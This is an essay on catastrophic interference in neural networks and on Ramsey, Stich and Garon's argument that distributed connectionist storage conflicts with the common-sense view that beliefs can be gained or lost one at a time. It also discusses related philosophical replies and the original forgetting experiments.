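# Catastrophic interference and whether a neural network can gain or lose one belief at a time

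## Beliefs, connection weights and the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt and near-total loss of a neural network's earlier learning when it is trained on something new. For engineers it is mostly an obstacle to building systems that keep learning, but it also bears on the philosophical question of whether a system that stores everything it knows in one shared set of numbers can have beliefs in the ordinary sense. According to common sense, a person can learn or forget a single fact while their other beliefs stay the same. If a network cannot do this, then either human memory is not much like the network, or common sense is wrong about what human memory contains.

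The case for taking the second possibility seriously comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls theirs the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intelligence with neural networks. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires, as common sense conceives them, do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if a certain family of network models gives the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They did not assert eliminativism itself, or that human memory works like these models. In 1990 they thought it too early to tell whether it does.

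### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit carries a number, its activation. Each connection carries another number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The rule, as Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, states it, is that unit *i* influences unit *j* by the activation of *i* times the weight from *i* to *j*. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit sums these influences, adds a constant of its own (its bias) and usually squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

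*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

Here *a* stands for activation, *w* for weight, *b* for bias and *f* for the squeezing function. In the simplest design, activation flows in one direction. The modeller sets a pattern of activation on a row of input units, activation passes through one or more rows of hidden units, and the modeller reads the answer from the output units.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at random values, and the usual training procedure, backpropagation, tunes them. It needs a training set, which is a list of inputs, each with the output that the modeller wants. The training program runs one input through the network and measures the gap between the actual output and the wanted one. It then works back from the output towards the input to find, for every weight, whether a small increase would widen the gap or narrow it, and moves the weight a little in the direction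 that narrows it. For the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* the step is

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = −*η* *δ*ⱼ *a*ᵢ

where *η* is a small number that fixes the size of the steps, and *δ*ⱼ is the rate at which the error grows as the total input to unit *j* grows. The program goes through the list again and again. Hundreds of thousands of rounds are typical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, and the method is a long way from explaining how an animal learns to avoid a food after one bad meal.

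According to the formula, a weight does not change when its sending unit's activation is zero, but it can change whenever that unit is active, no matter how many other items depend on the weight.

A network contains two sorts of numbers, activations and weights, and Smolensky writes a separate equation for each. While the network answers a question, only the activations change, and the next question erases them. During training, the weights change too. Smolensky writes, "Knowledge in a connectionist system lies in its connection strengths".

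Philosophers draw a similar distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent; the rest of the time he still has it, as a standing belief. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), if beliefs are mental representations, a standing belief is a stored one, and it becomes occurrent when something activates its content. Nearly all of a person's beliefs at a given moment are standing beliefs. If a network like this has standing beliefs, they must be somewhere in its weights and biases, because nothing else in it lasts.

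A modeller could build a network in which each item has its own weights, but training tends not to produce one. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, ended up with no unit for vowels and none for consonants. It distinguished them by two patterns of activity across all the hidden units, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism. When storage is spread out like this, the network has shared weights, meaning that each weight helps store many items and no item has weights to itself.

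### What common sense claims about beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon treat everyday psychology as a theory that posits beliefs and desires to explain what people do, though they grant that not everyone accepts that it is a theory. Showing that a theory is mistaken does not show that the things it posits don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets he wrote about exist. In other cases, people rejected the posited things along with the theory. They stopped believing in witches when they found better explanations for local calamities, and chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, rather than deciding that it had been oxygen all along, poorly described. The outcome depends on how deeply the new theory's entities differ from the old ones. Nobody has a principled measure of that difference, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon admit that the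 verdict is a judgment call. Their argument therefore needs a feature that is central to the ordinary conception of belief and that the networks plainly lack.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon use the term "propositional modularity" for the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and behaviour. The term goes back to Stich's 1983 work.

Functional discreteness does most of the work. It is the part of the claim on which each belief is a distinct state, able to come, go and act separately from the others. The illustration is a man named Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. The story is a little odd, but it makes sense. Ramsey and colleagues are careful about how much they rest on it. They accept that having this belief takes a good deal of background, since someone who had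 never heard of cars or refrigerators could not have it. They also accept that learning where the keys are often brings other beliefs along, for instance that they are not in his jacket pocket. What they claim is that, with the background in place, common sense is comfortable with the idea that Henry gains or loses this one belief and keeps the rest as they were. (Exactly which beliefs have to stay fixed for this to count is a further matter.)

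Beliefs must have meaning because common sense generalises over them by their content. If people believe that snow in the mountains will make the train late, and then learn that there is snow there, they will typically conclude that the train will be late. The rule covers everyone who has those beliefs, however much they differ otherwise. So "believes that dogs have fur" ought to pick out a real psychological kind, with laws that can be discovered.

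As an example of how beliefs cause behaviour, suppose that Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire, together with the belief that she could satisfy it there, could have caused her to go. According to common sense, there is a fact about which pair did so on this occasion, and one pair can cause an action while the other plays no part in it.

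Even among people who are sure that beliefs exist, how separately beliefs change is less settled than the Henry example suggests. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast a "web of belief" model, on which a change to any belief can alter the whole web, with "fragmented" models, on which updating one belief need not change others, even ones that logically depend on it. Beliefs could be distinct states on either model, but losing just one, as Henry does, looks harder on the web model.

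### Networks A and B

Many older models of memory fit the common-sense description. Ramsey and colleagues use the example of a semantic network in the style of Collins and Quillian's work from around 1970. Each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. The modeller can remove a proposition by deleting its node and links, which leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It is also clear which propositions take part in answering a question. If a search ends without activating the node for "Cats have paws", that proposition played no part in the answer.

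Against this they set a small neural network of their own, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next row, as is usual, that makes 68 weights and 5 biases, or 73 adjustable numbers in all. Each input is a string of sixteen digits. The first eight code an animal and the last eight a property. The training set held sixteen propositions, ten of them true and six false, and the authors ran backpropagation until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Four of the codes give the idea:

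| Proposition | Animal | Property | Wanted output | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false | A and B |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | true | B only |

Network A also correctly classified propositions that were not in its training set, giving "true" for "Cats have legs" and "false" for "Cats have scales". So it arguably stores information about animals, which raises the question of where it stores the belief that dogs have fur.

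According to Ramsey and colleagues, the network doesn't store a proposition in any particular place. Every question sends activation through many weights and hidden units, and each weight helps encode many propositions. The input codes support this point, since the first two input units are on for every proposition in the list, and the eight weights leading out of them therefore affect every answer the network gives. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about cats' paws played a part in the answer about dogs' fur.

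Network B stores one more proposition than Network A, yet nobody can pick out the part of it that stores the extra proposition. The two sets of weights differ in many places, and the differences do not correspond to anything that common sense would call a belief. Networks trained on a few more or fewer propositions would have different weights again. All of these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon hold that they have nothing else in common, described in terms of weights and activations, that could figure in a law. They call the class "chaotically disjunctive", and so not the psychological kind that common sense expected.

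Ramsey, Stich and Garon limit their conditional claim to models that meet three requirements: the weights store information in a widely distributed way, the individual hidden units do not stand for anything easily named (Smolensky calls this "subsymbolic"), and the modeller offers the network as an account of psychology itself. The last requirement matters because someone might take a network to be merely the machinery on which a symbolic memory runs, much as a word processor runs on transistors. The argument would then not threaten beliefs, because they would exist at the symbolic level.

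The comparison of Networks A and B has a serious gap as evidence about whether beliefs can change one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on all seventeen propositions together, rather than teaching the finished Network A that fish have eggs. The two networks are therefore less like Henry before and after his nap than like two people who grew up apart, one of whom happened to hear about fish eggs. Their brains would differ in countless ways, but nobody would infer that they couldn't learn a single fact on its own. Training also starts from random weights, so unless both networks started from the same weights, they could easily have ended up far apart even on identical training sets. The comparison includes no second network trained on the original sixteen propositions, which would show how much of the difference is due to "Fish have eggs."

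For this one proposition, the printed codes even suggest the opposite. Input units 9 and 10 are on for "Fish have eggs" and off for the other sixteen propositions. Under the training formula, the eight weights leading out of these units therefore do not change while Network A trains, and they contribute nothing to its sixteen answers. Someone could adjust only those eight weights in the finished network until the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they respond to "Fish have scales". The network would then output "true" for the new proposition, and its sixteen old outputs would stay exactly the same.

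This is an accident of the coding. A proposition like "Dogs have gills", whose active inputs are all used by other propositions too, could not be added so simply, and the adjusted network might well give "true" for "Dogs have eggs" as well. If backpropagation trained Network A on "Fish have eggs" alone, it would also change weights beyond those eight, including some on which the old answers depend. Still, adding "Fish have eggs" cannot have required the widespread differences between A and B.

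### Whether the coding is discrete after all

Ramsey and colleagues give their longest reply to the objection that their networks do store propositions discretely, but in a way that is hard to see. This objection has three versions.

The first objection starts from an ordinary computer. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that a person looking through memory would struggle to find it. The sentence is still a discrete item, because anyone who knew enough could erase it and leave the others untouched. Perhaps trained networks store beliefs in the same way. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reply that the burden of argument lies with the critic, who has offered a bare possibility and no reason to think it actual. But they concede that they cannot show such a coding to be impossible, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. Their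 position was reasonable in 1990, but the concession is large, since it makes the argument depend on what people find when they examine trained networks. Researchers can apply the test from the word-processor example by erasing one item and checking whether the rest survive.

A more specific suggestion is that the belief is the pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), apparently in hundredths. Those values fix a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own discrete point. But the distinction between occurrent and standing belief settles the matter in favor of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today. An activation pattern exists only while its input is present, and a network has at most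 one such pattern at a time, whereas a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once.

Critics then identified a belief with the disposition to produce the pattern instead of with the pattern itself. A sugar cube is soluble even when dry, and Network A is likewise disposed, whatever it is doing now, to reach (21, 75, 73, 12) when someone presents "Dogs have fur". Dispositions last, so they can be standing beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last but deny that they are discrete, because the same weights and biases underlie all of them. On their account, we therefore can't say that one disposition helped to produce an answer while another played no part. People ordinarily draw this distinction between the beliefs behind an inference. In Ramsey and colleagues' example, Inspector Clouseau might have reached his conclusion about the butler from either of two sets of facts.

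This last reply addresses only half of functional discreteness. It shows that dispositions of this kind do not act separately, but not that they cannot be gained or lost separately. A network might lose its disposition to answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" and keep every other disposition, even though the same 73 numbers underlie them all. Whether this can happen depends on what training does to the weights, and comparing two finished networks will not reveal it.

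Ramsey, Stich and Garon encountered a version of this problem among complaints that networks like theirs are not serious models of human memory. Some critics, including Daniel Dennett, doubted that anyone could scale the networks up from twenty propositions to several thousand. Others held that the networks could not generalise, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon answer them with the example "Cats have legs". A further complaint was that people take in facts one at a time. If Henry is told where the keys are, he will remember it without anything like the massive retraining that a network such as A would need to learn one new proposition.

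Ramsey and colleagues give no detailed answer to this, because they do not think they need one. A conditional with a false first half is true, so if networks of this sort turn out to be bad models of people, "we win by default". They quote the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that one man's *ponens* is another man's *tollens*, and they would not be surprised if opponents of connectionism such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn welcomed the conditional as a reason to reject the networks.

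The logic is fine, but the argument has a difficulty. The more firmly shared weights rule out learning or losing one fact at a time, the clearer it is that such networks contain nothing like beliefs as common sense conceives them. But this also makes it less likely that people store what they know in that way, because people do seem to learn facts one at a time.

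## What it means to gain or lose one belief alone

When Henry wakes from his nap having forgotten only where the car keys are, at least four things could be true of the belief he has lost. It may have had its own physical place in his head. It may have been open to independent change, meaning he could gain or lose it while every belief not rationally connected with it stayed the same. He may have acquired it by atomistic learning, which is training on that item alone. In that case, somebody told him once where the keys were, and he did not have to review everything else he knew. And the belief may have acted separately, influencing what he did on some occasions but not on others. A system can have some of these properties without the others, so evidence against one need not count against the rest.

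### Four kinds of separateness

The memory addresses in the word-processor example are scattered, but each belongs to one sentence, so a user can erase that sentence alone. An item can also be changed alone when it shares all of its storage with another item. Suppose a clerk has to keep two numbers, 50 and 30, and writes down only their sum, 80, and their difference, 20. Each entry helps to store both numbers. If the first number rises to 54, the clerk adds 4 to both entries, making them 84 and 24. Half the sum of the new entries is 54, the new first number, and half their difference is 30, the unchanged second number.

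It does not guarantee atomistic learning either. A clerk who hears only that the first number is now 54 might raise the sum to 88 and leave the difference at 20. The entries then give 54 for the first number, but 34 instead of 30 for the second. Infinitely many pairs of entries give 54 for the first number, but only one also keeps the second at 30. A clerk who checks both numbers can always find that pair, while one who checks only the first will find it only by luck or because the method of correction happens to favour it. The complaint that a network would need massive retraining to learn where Henry's keys are is about atomistic learning. A network that had to go over all its old propositions to add a new one could still finish with every old answer intact.

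Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* cites a very simple neural network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a modeller can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is spread out. The example doesn't establish whether this is possible in large networks.

Storing beliefs in separate places does not guarantee that they can change independently. Each sentence in a bound notebook has its own place on the page, but an owner who can remove a sentence only by tearing out the page will lose thirty others with it. Much therefore depends on the process that makes the change. A modeller who knew every connection weight might make a change by hand that no amount of ordinary training would produce. Henry's nap is an ordinary process, so it should be compared with what ordinary learning does to a network. Changes made by hand are relevant mainly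 to what the network could store in principle.

Separate action is a further matter. Someone can lift one brass weight off a kitchen scale without touching the others, but while they are all on the pan they all press down, and none of them is ever idle. Common sense allows beliefs and desires to be idle. Alice's desire to send e-mail may have been idle when she went to her office, and Ramsey and colleagues add that it might have taken over if she had not wanted to see her research assistant. They also think it perfectly possible for a man to believe for a long time that his keys are in the refrigerator while he goes on searching the bedroom. Nothing in the definition of independent change requires this. (In minds the two might still be linked for some other reason.)

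### Collateral change and rational consequence

We don't expect Henry to change only one belief, since the news about the keys also gives him a reason not to look in his jacket pocket. Similarly, a woman who learns her aunt's phone number may notice that it has no even digits, or that it starts with the same digits as her dentist's. She has a reason for these extra beliefs, so she still learned the number by itself. But if she also forgot her own address or began to think her aunt was left-handed, those would be collateral changes, which are changes in other beliefs that the new belief gives no reason for.

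Egan questions whether anyone loses strictly one belief. If Henry has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, then he presumably no longer believes that he unplugged something, or that nobody can reach him by phone, and people ordinarily count these as different beliefs. She treats this as a qualification and otherwise accepts that common sense includes something like propositional modularity. The definition of independent change already allows for such losses, because the other beliefs are rationally connected with the one Henry forgot. But losses are less tidy than gains, since Henry might still believe that nobody can reach him after forgetting why. People often keep a conclusion after they have lost the grounds for it, and it would be odd to call either keeping or losing it a fault.

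Subject matter is a poor guide to which beliefs are connected, because the connections depend on what else a person believes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, imagine someone who got all of their beliefs about pop music and palaeontology from one informant and has since concluded that the informant is a liar. That one conclusion bears on the person's beliefs about both subjects.

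Resemblance between propositions makes it harder to tell whether a network has gained one belief alone. A child who learns that robins lay eggs has some reason to expect the same of sparrows, and much less reason to expect it of bats. If a network starts to answer "true" to propositions that resemble a new one, it may be generalising sensibly or corrupting what it had learned before. The change in the weights looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a standard, independent of the network, for what the new information supports.

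### A measure

Probability theory offers such a standard for gains. Let *P*(*b*) be how strongly a learner believes *b* beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *e* be the new information. A rational learner would then believe *b* with strength *P*(*b* | *e*), the probability of *b* given *e*. If this is the same as *P*(*b*), the new information gives no reason to change *b*, and *b* is unconnected. If it differs, *b* is connected. Let *P*′(*b*) be how strongly the learner actually believes *b* afterwards, judged from a network's output or a person's rating of their own confidence. Three numbers then describe the episode, where *t* is the target belief:

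Target change = *P*′(*t*) − *P*(*t*)

Connected error = the average of |*P*′(*b*) − *P*(*b* | *e*)| over the connected beliefs

Collateral change = the average of |*P*′(*b*) − *P*(*b*)| over the unconnected beliefs

None of the three is much use alone. A learner who ignores everything has a perfect score for collateral change. Here is how some possible responses to the news about the keys would come out:

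| Response | Target change | Connected error | Collateral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no notice | None | High | None |
| Repeats the news, but still expects to find the keys in his pocket | Large | High | None |
| Stops expecting them in his pocket, but forgets where he works | Large | Low | High |
| Changes as common sense supposes Henry does | Large | Low | None |

A small average collateral change can hide many lost beliefs. If a person has ten thousand unconnected beliefs and the lesson wipes out fifty of them, the average is only 0.005. An experimenter should therefore also report the worst cases and how many there were. Two learners are comparable only if the target belief has changed equally in both, because a learner who has barely absorbed the lesson has had little chance to lose other beliefs. People's answers also drift from day to day without any lesson, so a test on people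 needs a comparison group who get no lesson.

Forgetting has no counterpart to *P*(*b* | *e*), because it is not a response to evidence. For Henry's nap, the measure is therefore only whether he lost the target belief and kept the unconnected ones. No experimenter can ask Henry about everything he believes, so any claim that he lost nothing else is an estimate from a sample of questions. The sample should cover the beliefs most like the target, such as where he keeps his other keys, as well as remote ones.

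### Always, usually or possibly

The requirement could also mean that people always gain and lose beliefs without collateral change, that they usually do, or only that they can. People sometimes learn a new phone number and then confuse it with the old one, which casts doubt on "always". Ramsey and colleagues claim only that single change is possible, given the background beliefs. They write that it "typically" makes sense to say that someone has gained or lost a single belief, but "typically" describes how often the statement makes sense, not how often it is true.

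Choosing the weakest version of the requirement makes their claim about common sense very safe, but it makes the other half of their argument harder to establish. A single episode in which the target belief changed a lot and no other belief changed would show that a system meets the requirement. To show that networks with shared weights fail it, someone would have to establish that no ordinary process could ever change any one of their beliefs alone. A dramatic loss of beliefs in one training run would not be enough.

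In ordinary life, people also seem to assume that a belief can usually be gained or lost alone, not just that this is possible. Someone who gives directions to a stranger does not worry that the stranger will forget where he parked. If people's beliefs did not usually change one at a time, common sense would be badly wrong about learning. It would not immediately follow that there are no beliefs, since beliefs might exist and tend to change in groups.

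### Whether common sense requires anything of the kind

Several philosophers think that even the modest claim attributes too much theory to ordinary people, or at least that it implies nothing about the inside of the head. Egan argues that everyday psychology treats beliefs as inner states that have meaning and cause behaviour, but includes no view about what those states consist of. Part of her evidence is that children use the concepts of belief, desire and intention competently by the age of six or seven, with no sign that they have also acquired a general belief that a cause must be a separate structure. Adults agree remarkably well about who believes what, though most of them have no idea what a belief is made of, and it could be "some sort of mysterious soulstuff" without affecting how they predict one another.

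She adds that a state can be discrete in one science without corresponding to anything discrete in the more basic science beneath it. Molecular geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct item with a distinct effect, but the chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. *Beyond Eliminativism* contains a related argument that a good higher-level description can group physically quite different mechanisms together, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it does not pick out discrete states of processing. This bears on the complaint that networks which store "Dogs have fur" have nothing else in common, because they may not need anything else in common as long as they behave alike in the ways that everyday generalisations describe.

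Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, reach a similar position from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Such a theory can be false of something, as it is of the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires. But because the theory concerns only roles, they hold that the evidence that people satisfy it is especially strong. Egan agrees that it could be false, but only if most "humans" were robots whose limbs and speech Martian scientists controlled remotely.

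Martin Davies, whom Egan discusses, believes that common sense demands more. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that both are unmarried. According to Davies, both inferences come from one capacity, mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and a single inner state must explain both. Networks with distributed storage typically contain no such state, so he concludes that a creature that ran on one would not be a thinker. In his view, a critic who replies that people are obviously thinkers regardless of what is inside them has fallen back on behaviourism. Egan accepts the common capacity but denies that ordinary people have any opinion about how it works. She fairly answers the charge of behaviourism with the remote-controlled robots, which behave exactly like people but have no beliefs of their own. Davies has given a reason to expect a common mechanism, which is a good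 hypothesis for psychologists to investigate, but he has not shown that everyone who talks about bachelors already accepts it.

Bogdan gives the most sceptical treatment of propositional modularity in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, where he argues that the idea can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, it means only that something in the head implements beliefs, much as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. This is compatible with common sense, but no discovery about networks could refute it. On a strong reading, the machinery itself must consist of discrete, meaningful parts. Discoveries about networks could refute this claim, but it was never part of common sense.

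Bogdan also distinguishes saying what someone believes from describing what is in their head. An observer can truly say that David believes the sand is hot even if David is a small child or a chimpanzee and speaks no language. A statement that can be true of such different minds, he argues, is unlikely to describe their machinery. It may summarise what David does, or help the observer to simulate him. Bogdan suspects that everyday explanations succeed because they do not depend on cognitive architecture.

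These arguments are persuasive against requiring that beliefs be stored in separate places. It doesn't matter to Henry or his family whether the belief about the keys has its own patch of brain. The arguments are much weaker against requiring that beliefs can change independently, because that requirement concerns what happens to a person's beliefs, not what the beliefs consist of. The clerk's entries meet it without having separate parts, and the same entries fail it when they are corrected by a different method. Bogdan's dilemma overlooks this kind of requirement, which is strong enough for a system to fail and weak enough to be part of common sense. Even if attributing a belief were only a way of summarising what people do, we could still ask whether a lesson changes one line of the summary or fifty. And if beliefs are whatever plays a certain role, that role may well include being gained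 and lost separately. The evidence would then have to include how people change when they learn, as well as how they ordinarily act.

### Webs and fragments

Holism is a different kind of objection, because its defenders do have a view about how beliefs change. W. V. Quine held that experience bears on beliefs as a group. If Henry opens the refrigerator and finds no keys, he can give up the belief that they are there, that his wife was telling the truth, or even that he is in his own kitchen. Bendaña and Mandelbaum note that Quine compared a person's beliefs to a field of forces that experience constantly readjusts, and later, with J. S. Ullian, to a web. Scholars disagree about whether he meant this as a description of how people store beliefs. In Donald Davidson's holism, a belief has the content it does because of its place among other beliefs, so nobody could believe that a cat is up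 an oak tree without believing a good deal about cats and trees.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon largely concede Davidson's point when they require background beliefs. On a more extreme version, the content of each belief depends on all the others, so any lesson alters everything a person believes. But then two people who disagreed about anything could never share a belief, and everyday generalisations about believers would fail for humans too, whatever their memories were like. Quine's point that connected beliefs change in groups is compatible with independent change. It would be a threat only if every belief were connected with every other, because no beliefs would then be left for collateral change to damage. A holist can rightly say that any belief *could* come to bear on any other, as the case of the lying informant shows, but news about the keys gives Henry no reason now to revise his view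 that nine threes are twenty-seven. The holist can also fairly insist that the boundary between connected and unconnected beliefs is blurred, and that many beliefs bear faintly on one another. An experimenter would therefore have to set a threshold below which an expected change counts as none.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum reject the single web altogether. They think that people keep their beliefs in many separate stores, or fragments, which different circumstances bring into use. They set the two pictures against each other roughly as follows, without claiming that any philosopher has held every part of the web picture:

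| | Single web | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One store | Many stores, each accessible without the others |
| Revision | Sensitive to the whole set of beliefs | Normally within one fragment at a time |
| Contradictions | The system removes them | They can last if the two beliefs are in different fragments |
| Copies of a belief | One | Possibly many |
| Most resistant beliefs | Those whose loss would require the most other changes | Those with the most copies |

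In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and for one group the next message retracted this. After a ten-minute distraction, the participants answered questions about the fire. Ninety per cent of those who had seen a correction still mentioned the paint or the gas, for instance to explain the toxic fumes, although over 90 per cent of the group that saw the immediate correction could recall it. The target belief had changed, but the connected beliefs had not changed with it. This is the opposite fault to the collateral change in catastrophic interference, where a learner alters far too much.

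The best defense of the web is that these results may reflect how people access beliefs, not how they store them. A person who searched a single store poorly would also give answers that depended on how the question was asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they have no idea how to tell bad search from fragmented storage, and they count stores as separate if a person can consult only one at a time. They also assume that relying on a claim in an inference is enough for believing it. A participant who wrote "burning paint" may instead have given the only explanation the story offered, without believing it. On either account, the experiment shows that people can accept a correction without following through on its consequences, which is hard to reconcile with a web that readjusts throughout.

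If beliefs are fragmented, changing one alone should be easier, since a revision normally changes only one fragment. But it is less clear what counts as losing a belief. Conditioning is the simplest example. A dog learns in one place that a bell means food, then hears the bell without food in a second place until it stops salivating. Back in the first place, it salivates at the bell again. This happens even after long unlearning, up to 160 trials in one study that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite. They explain it by supposing that the dog had more than one copy of the association and that the unlearning changed only the copy in use at the time. Henry might likewise have several copies of his belief about the keys. Someone who asked him only in the bedroom could conclude that he had lost the belief, even though he would still answer correctly in the kitchen.

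## The experiments that found catastrophic interference

The name comes from Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen's *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a network on one set of simple sums and then on another, and it lost nearly all of the first set within a few rounds of training on the second. Modellers already knew that new training could disturb old learning in such networks, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that people tended to describe the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid, so hardly anyone had studied it closely. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff reported a similar loss in models of recognition memory. The networks of that period were small, but deep networks still tend to forget in this way when trained on something new, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

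### Ones and twos

The arithmetic network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt it and described its coding in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* Three neighbouring input units in a row of twelve stood for the first digit of a sum, three in a second row of twelve stood for the second digit, and the remaining four input units coded the operation. The output used the same three-unit code for each digit of the answer, so the correct output for 1 + 3 was 04. Digits that differed by one shared two of their three units.

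McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 "ones" sums, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9. They continued until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the list. They then switched to 17 "twos", 2 + 1 through 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 through 9 + 2. They gave the network no more practice on the ones as a set, but kept testing it on them. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with the same settings, averaging over five runs where the original had two, and also recorded how far the outputs were from their targets:

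| Passes through the twos | Ones correct, original | Ones correct, replication | Mean error on the ones, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.038 |
| 1 | 57% | 54% | 0.734 |
| 2 | 30% | – | – |
| 5 | 20% | 18% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1% | – | – |
| 15 | 0% | – | – |

The final zero is a little puzzling, since 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 were on both lists and training on the twos kept teaching them. It presumably excludes those two problems. Hetherington and Seidenberg assigned each of them to only one list, giving two lists of 16 with no overlap. In a further ten runs, they found that the network lost most of the ones but still got 12.5 per cent of them right after 40 passes through the twos.

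### Two adjectives for one syllable

McCloskey and Cohen modelled their second experiment on a human one. In the human experiment, people learn an adjective for each of eight nonsense syllables, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables, and can afterwards recall about half of the first list. In the network version, which McLaren (1993) explains in *APECS*, each input combines a syllable with a signal that indicates which list is in use. For example, "dax" might go with "regal" in the first list and "keen" in the second.

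"Dax" can go with "regal" in list 1 and "keen" in list 2, so someone who learns the second pairing has no reason to give up the first. But after training on list 2, the network answered "keen" even when the input specified list 1. Very little training on list 2 erased nearly all of what the network had learned from list 1. McCloskey and Cohen got the same result whether each syllable had its own input unit or a pattern spread over several.

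Alternating between the two lists trained the network to 100 per cent accuracy on both, so some set of weights could store both. Training on one list and then the other did not find those weights, because the second stage corrected errors only on the second list.

McLaren reran a tiny version of the experiment with two syllables and a slightly modified form of backpropagation. The training was heavy, with 25,000 weight changes for each pair in a list. Again, learning the second list destroyed the network's memory of the first, and alternating between the lists preserved both. McLaren argues that the network has to suppress "regal" to answer "keen", and that the weights it found for the first list don't let it do this for the second list alone.

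McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, overtraining the network on the first list, freezing some of the weights, and changing the target values for the output units. None of these solved the problem. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, so it seems unlikely that the arithmetic network was too small.

The learning rate is harder to judge. In the arithmetic experiment it was 0.25, which McCloskey and Cohen considered conservative, though a handbook of the time recommended a rule that would have given about 0.036. With smaller steps, accuracy on the ones would presumably decline more slowly from pass to pass, but the network would also need more passes to learn the twos. A fair comparison of learning rates would measure how many ones the network has lost by the time it reaches the same accuracy on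 the twos, which a table that counts passes does not show.

### Whether the scoring makes the loss look sudden

These early experiments are commonly described as using an exact score, which counts an old item as kept only if every output unit is within 0.5 of its target. If the targets are 0 and 1, each unit has to be on the right side of halfway, and with 24 output units a small decline in each can cause a large drop in the score. If each unit independently has a 99 per cent chance of being on the right side, the network gets 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, of its answers right. At 95 per cent per unit, it gets 29 per cent right, and at 90 per cent, only 8 per cent. Real output units do not go wrong independently, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how gradual damage could look like sudden forgetting.

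The percentages in the table come at least partly from a more forgiving rule. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a "best match" criterion and say that McCloskey and Cohen did too. The modeller compares the output with the pattern for every possible answer and counts the sum as correct if the right answer's pattern is closest, even if some units have the wrong activation.

Best match still scores each sum as either right or wrong. The patterns for 04 and 05 differ in only two of the 24 units. One should be on for 4 and off for 5, and the other should be on for 5 and off for 4. When the second becomes slightly more active than the first, a correct answer of 4 becomes an incorrect 5. If training on the twos shifts the outputs for many of the ones in the same direction, those answers can all become wrong within a pass or two.

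The error column has no threshold, so it is a better guide to whether the loss was sudden. It adds up the squared distance of every output unit from its target, which Hetherington and Seidenberg set at 0.9 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". A network that gave a clean 05 instead of 04 would have two units wrong by 0.8 each, for an error of 1.28. After five passes through the twos, the mean error on the old sums was 1.41, which is worse than if the network had confidently answered each one with the next number up. More than half of the increase in error came in the first pass, so the forgetting was abrupt here even though a strict score can exaggerate abruptness.

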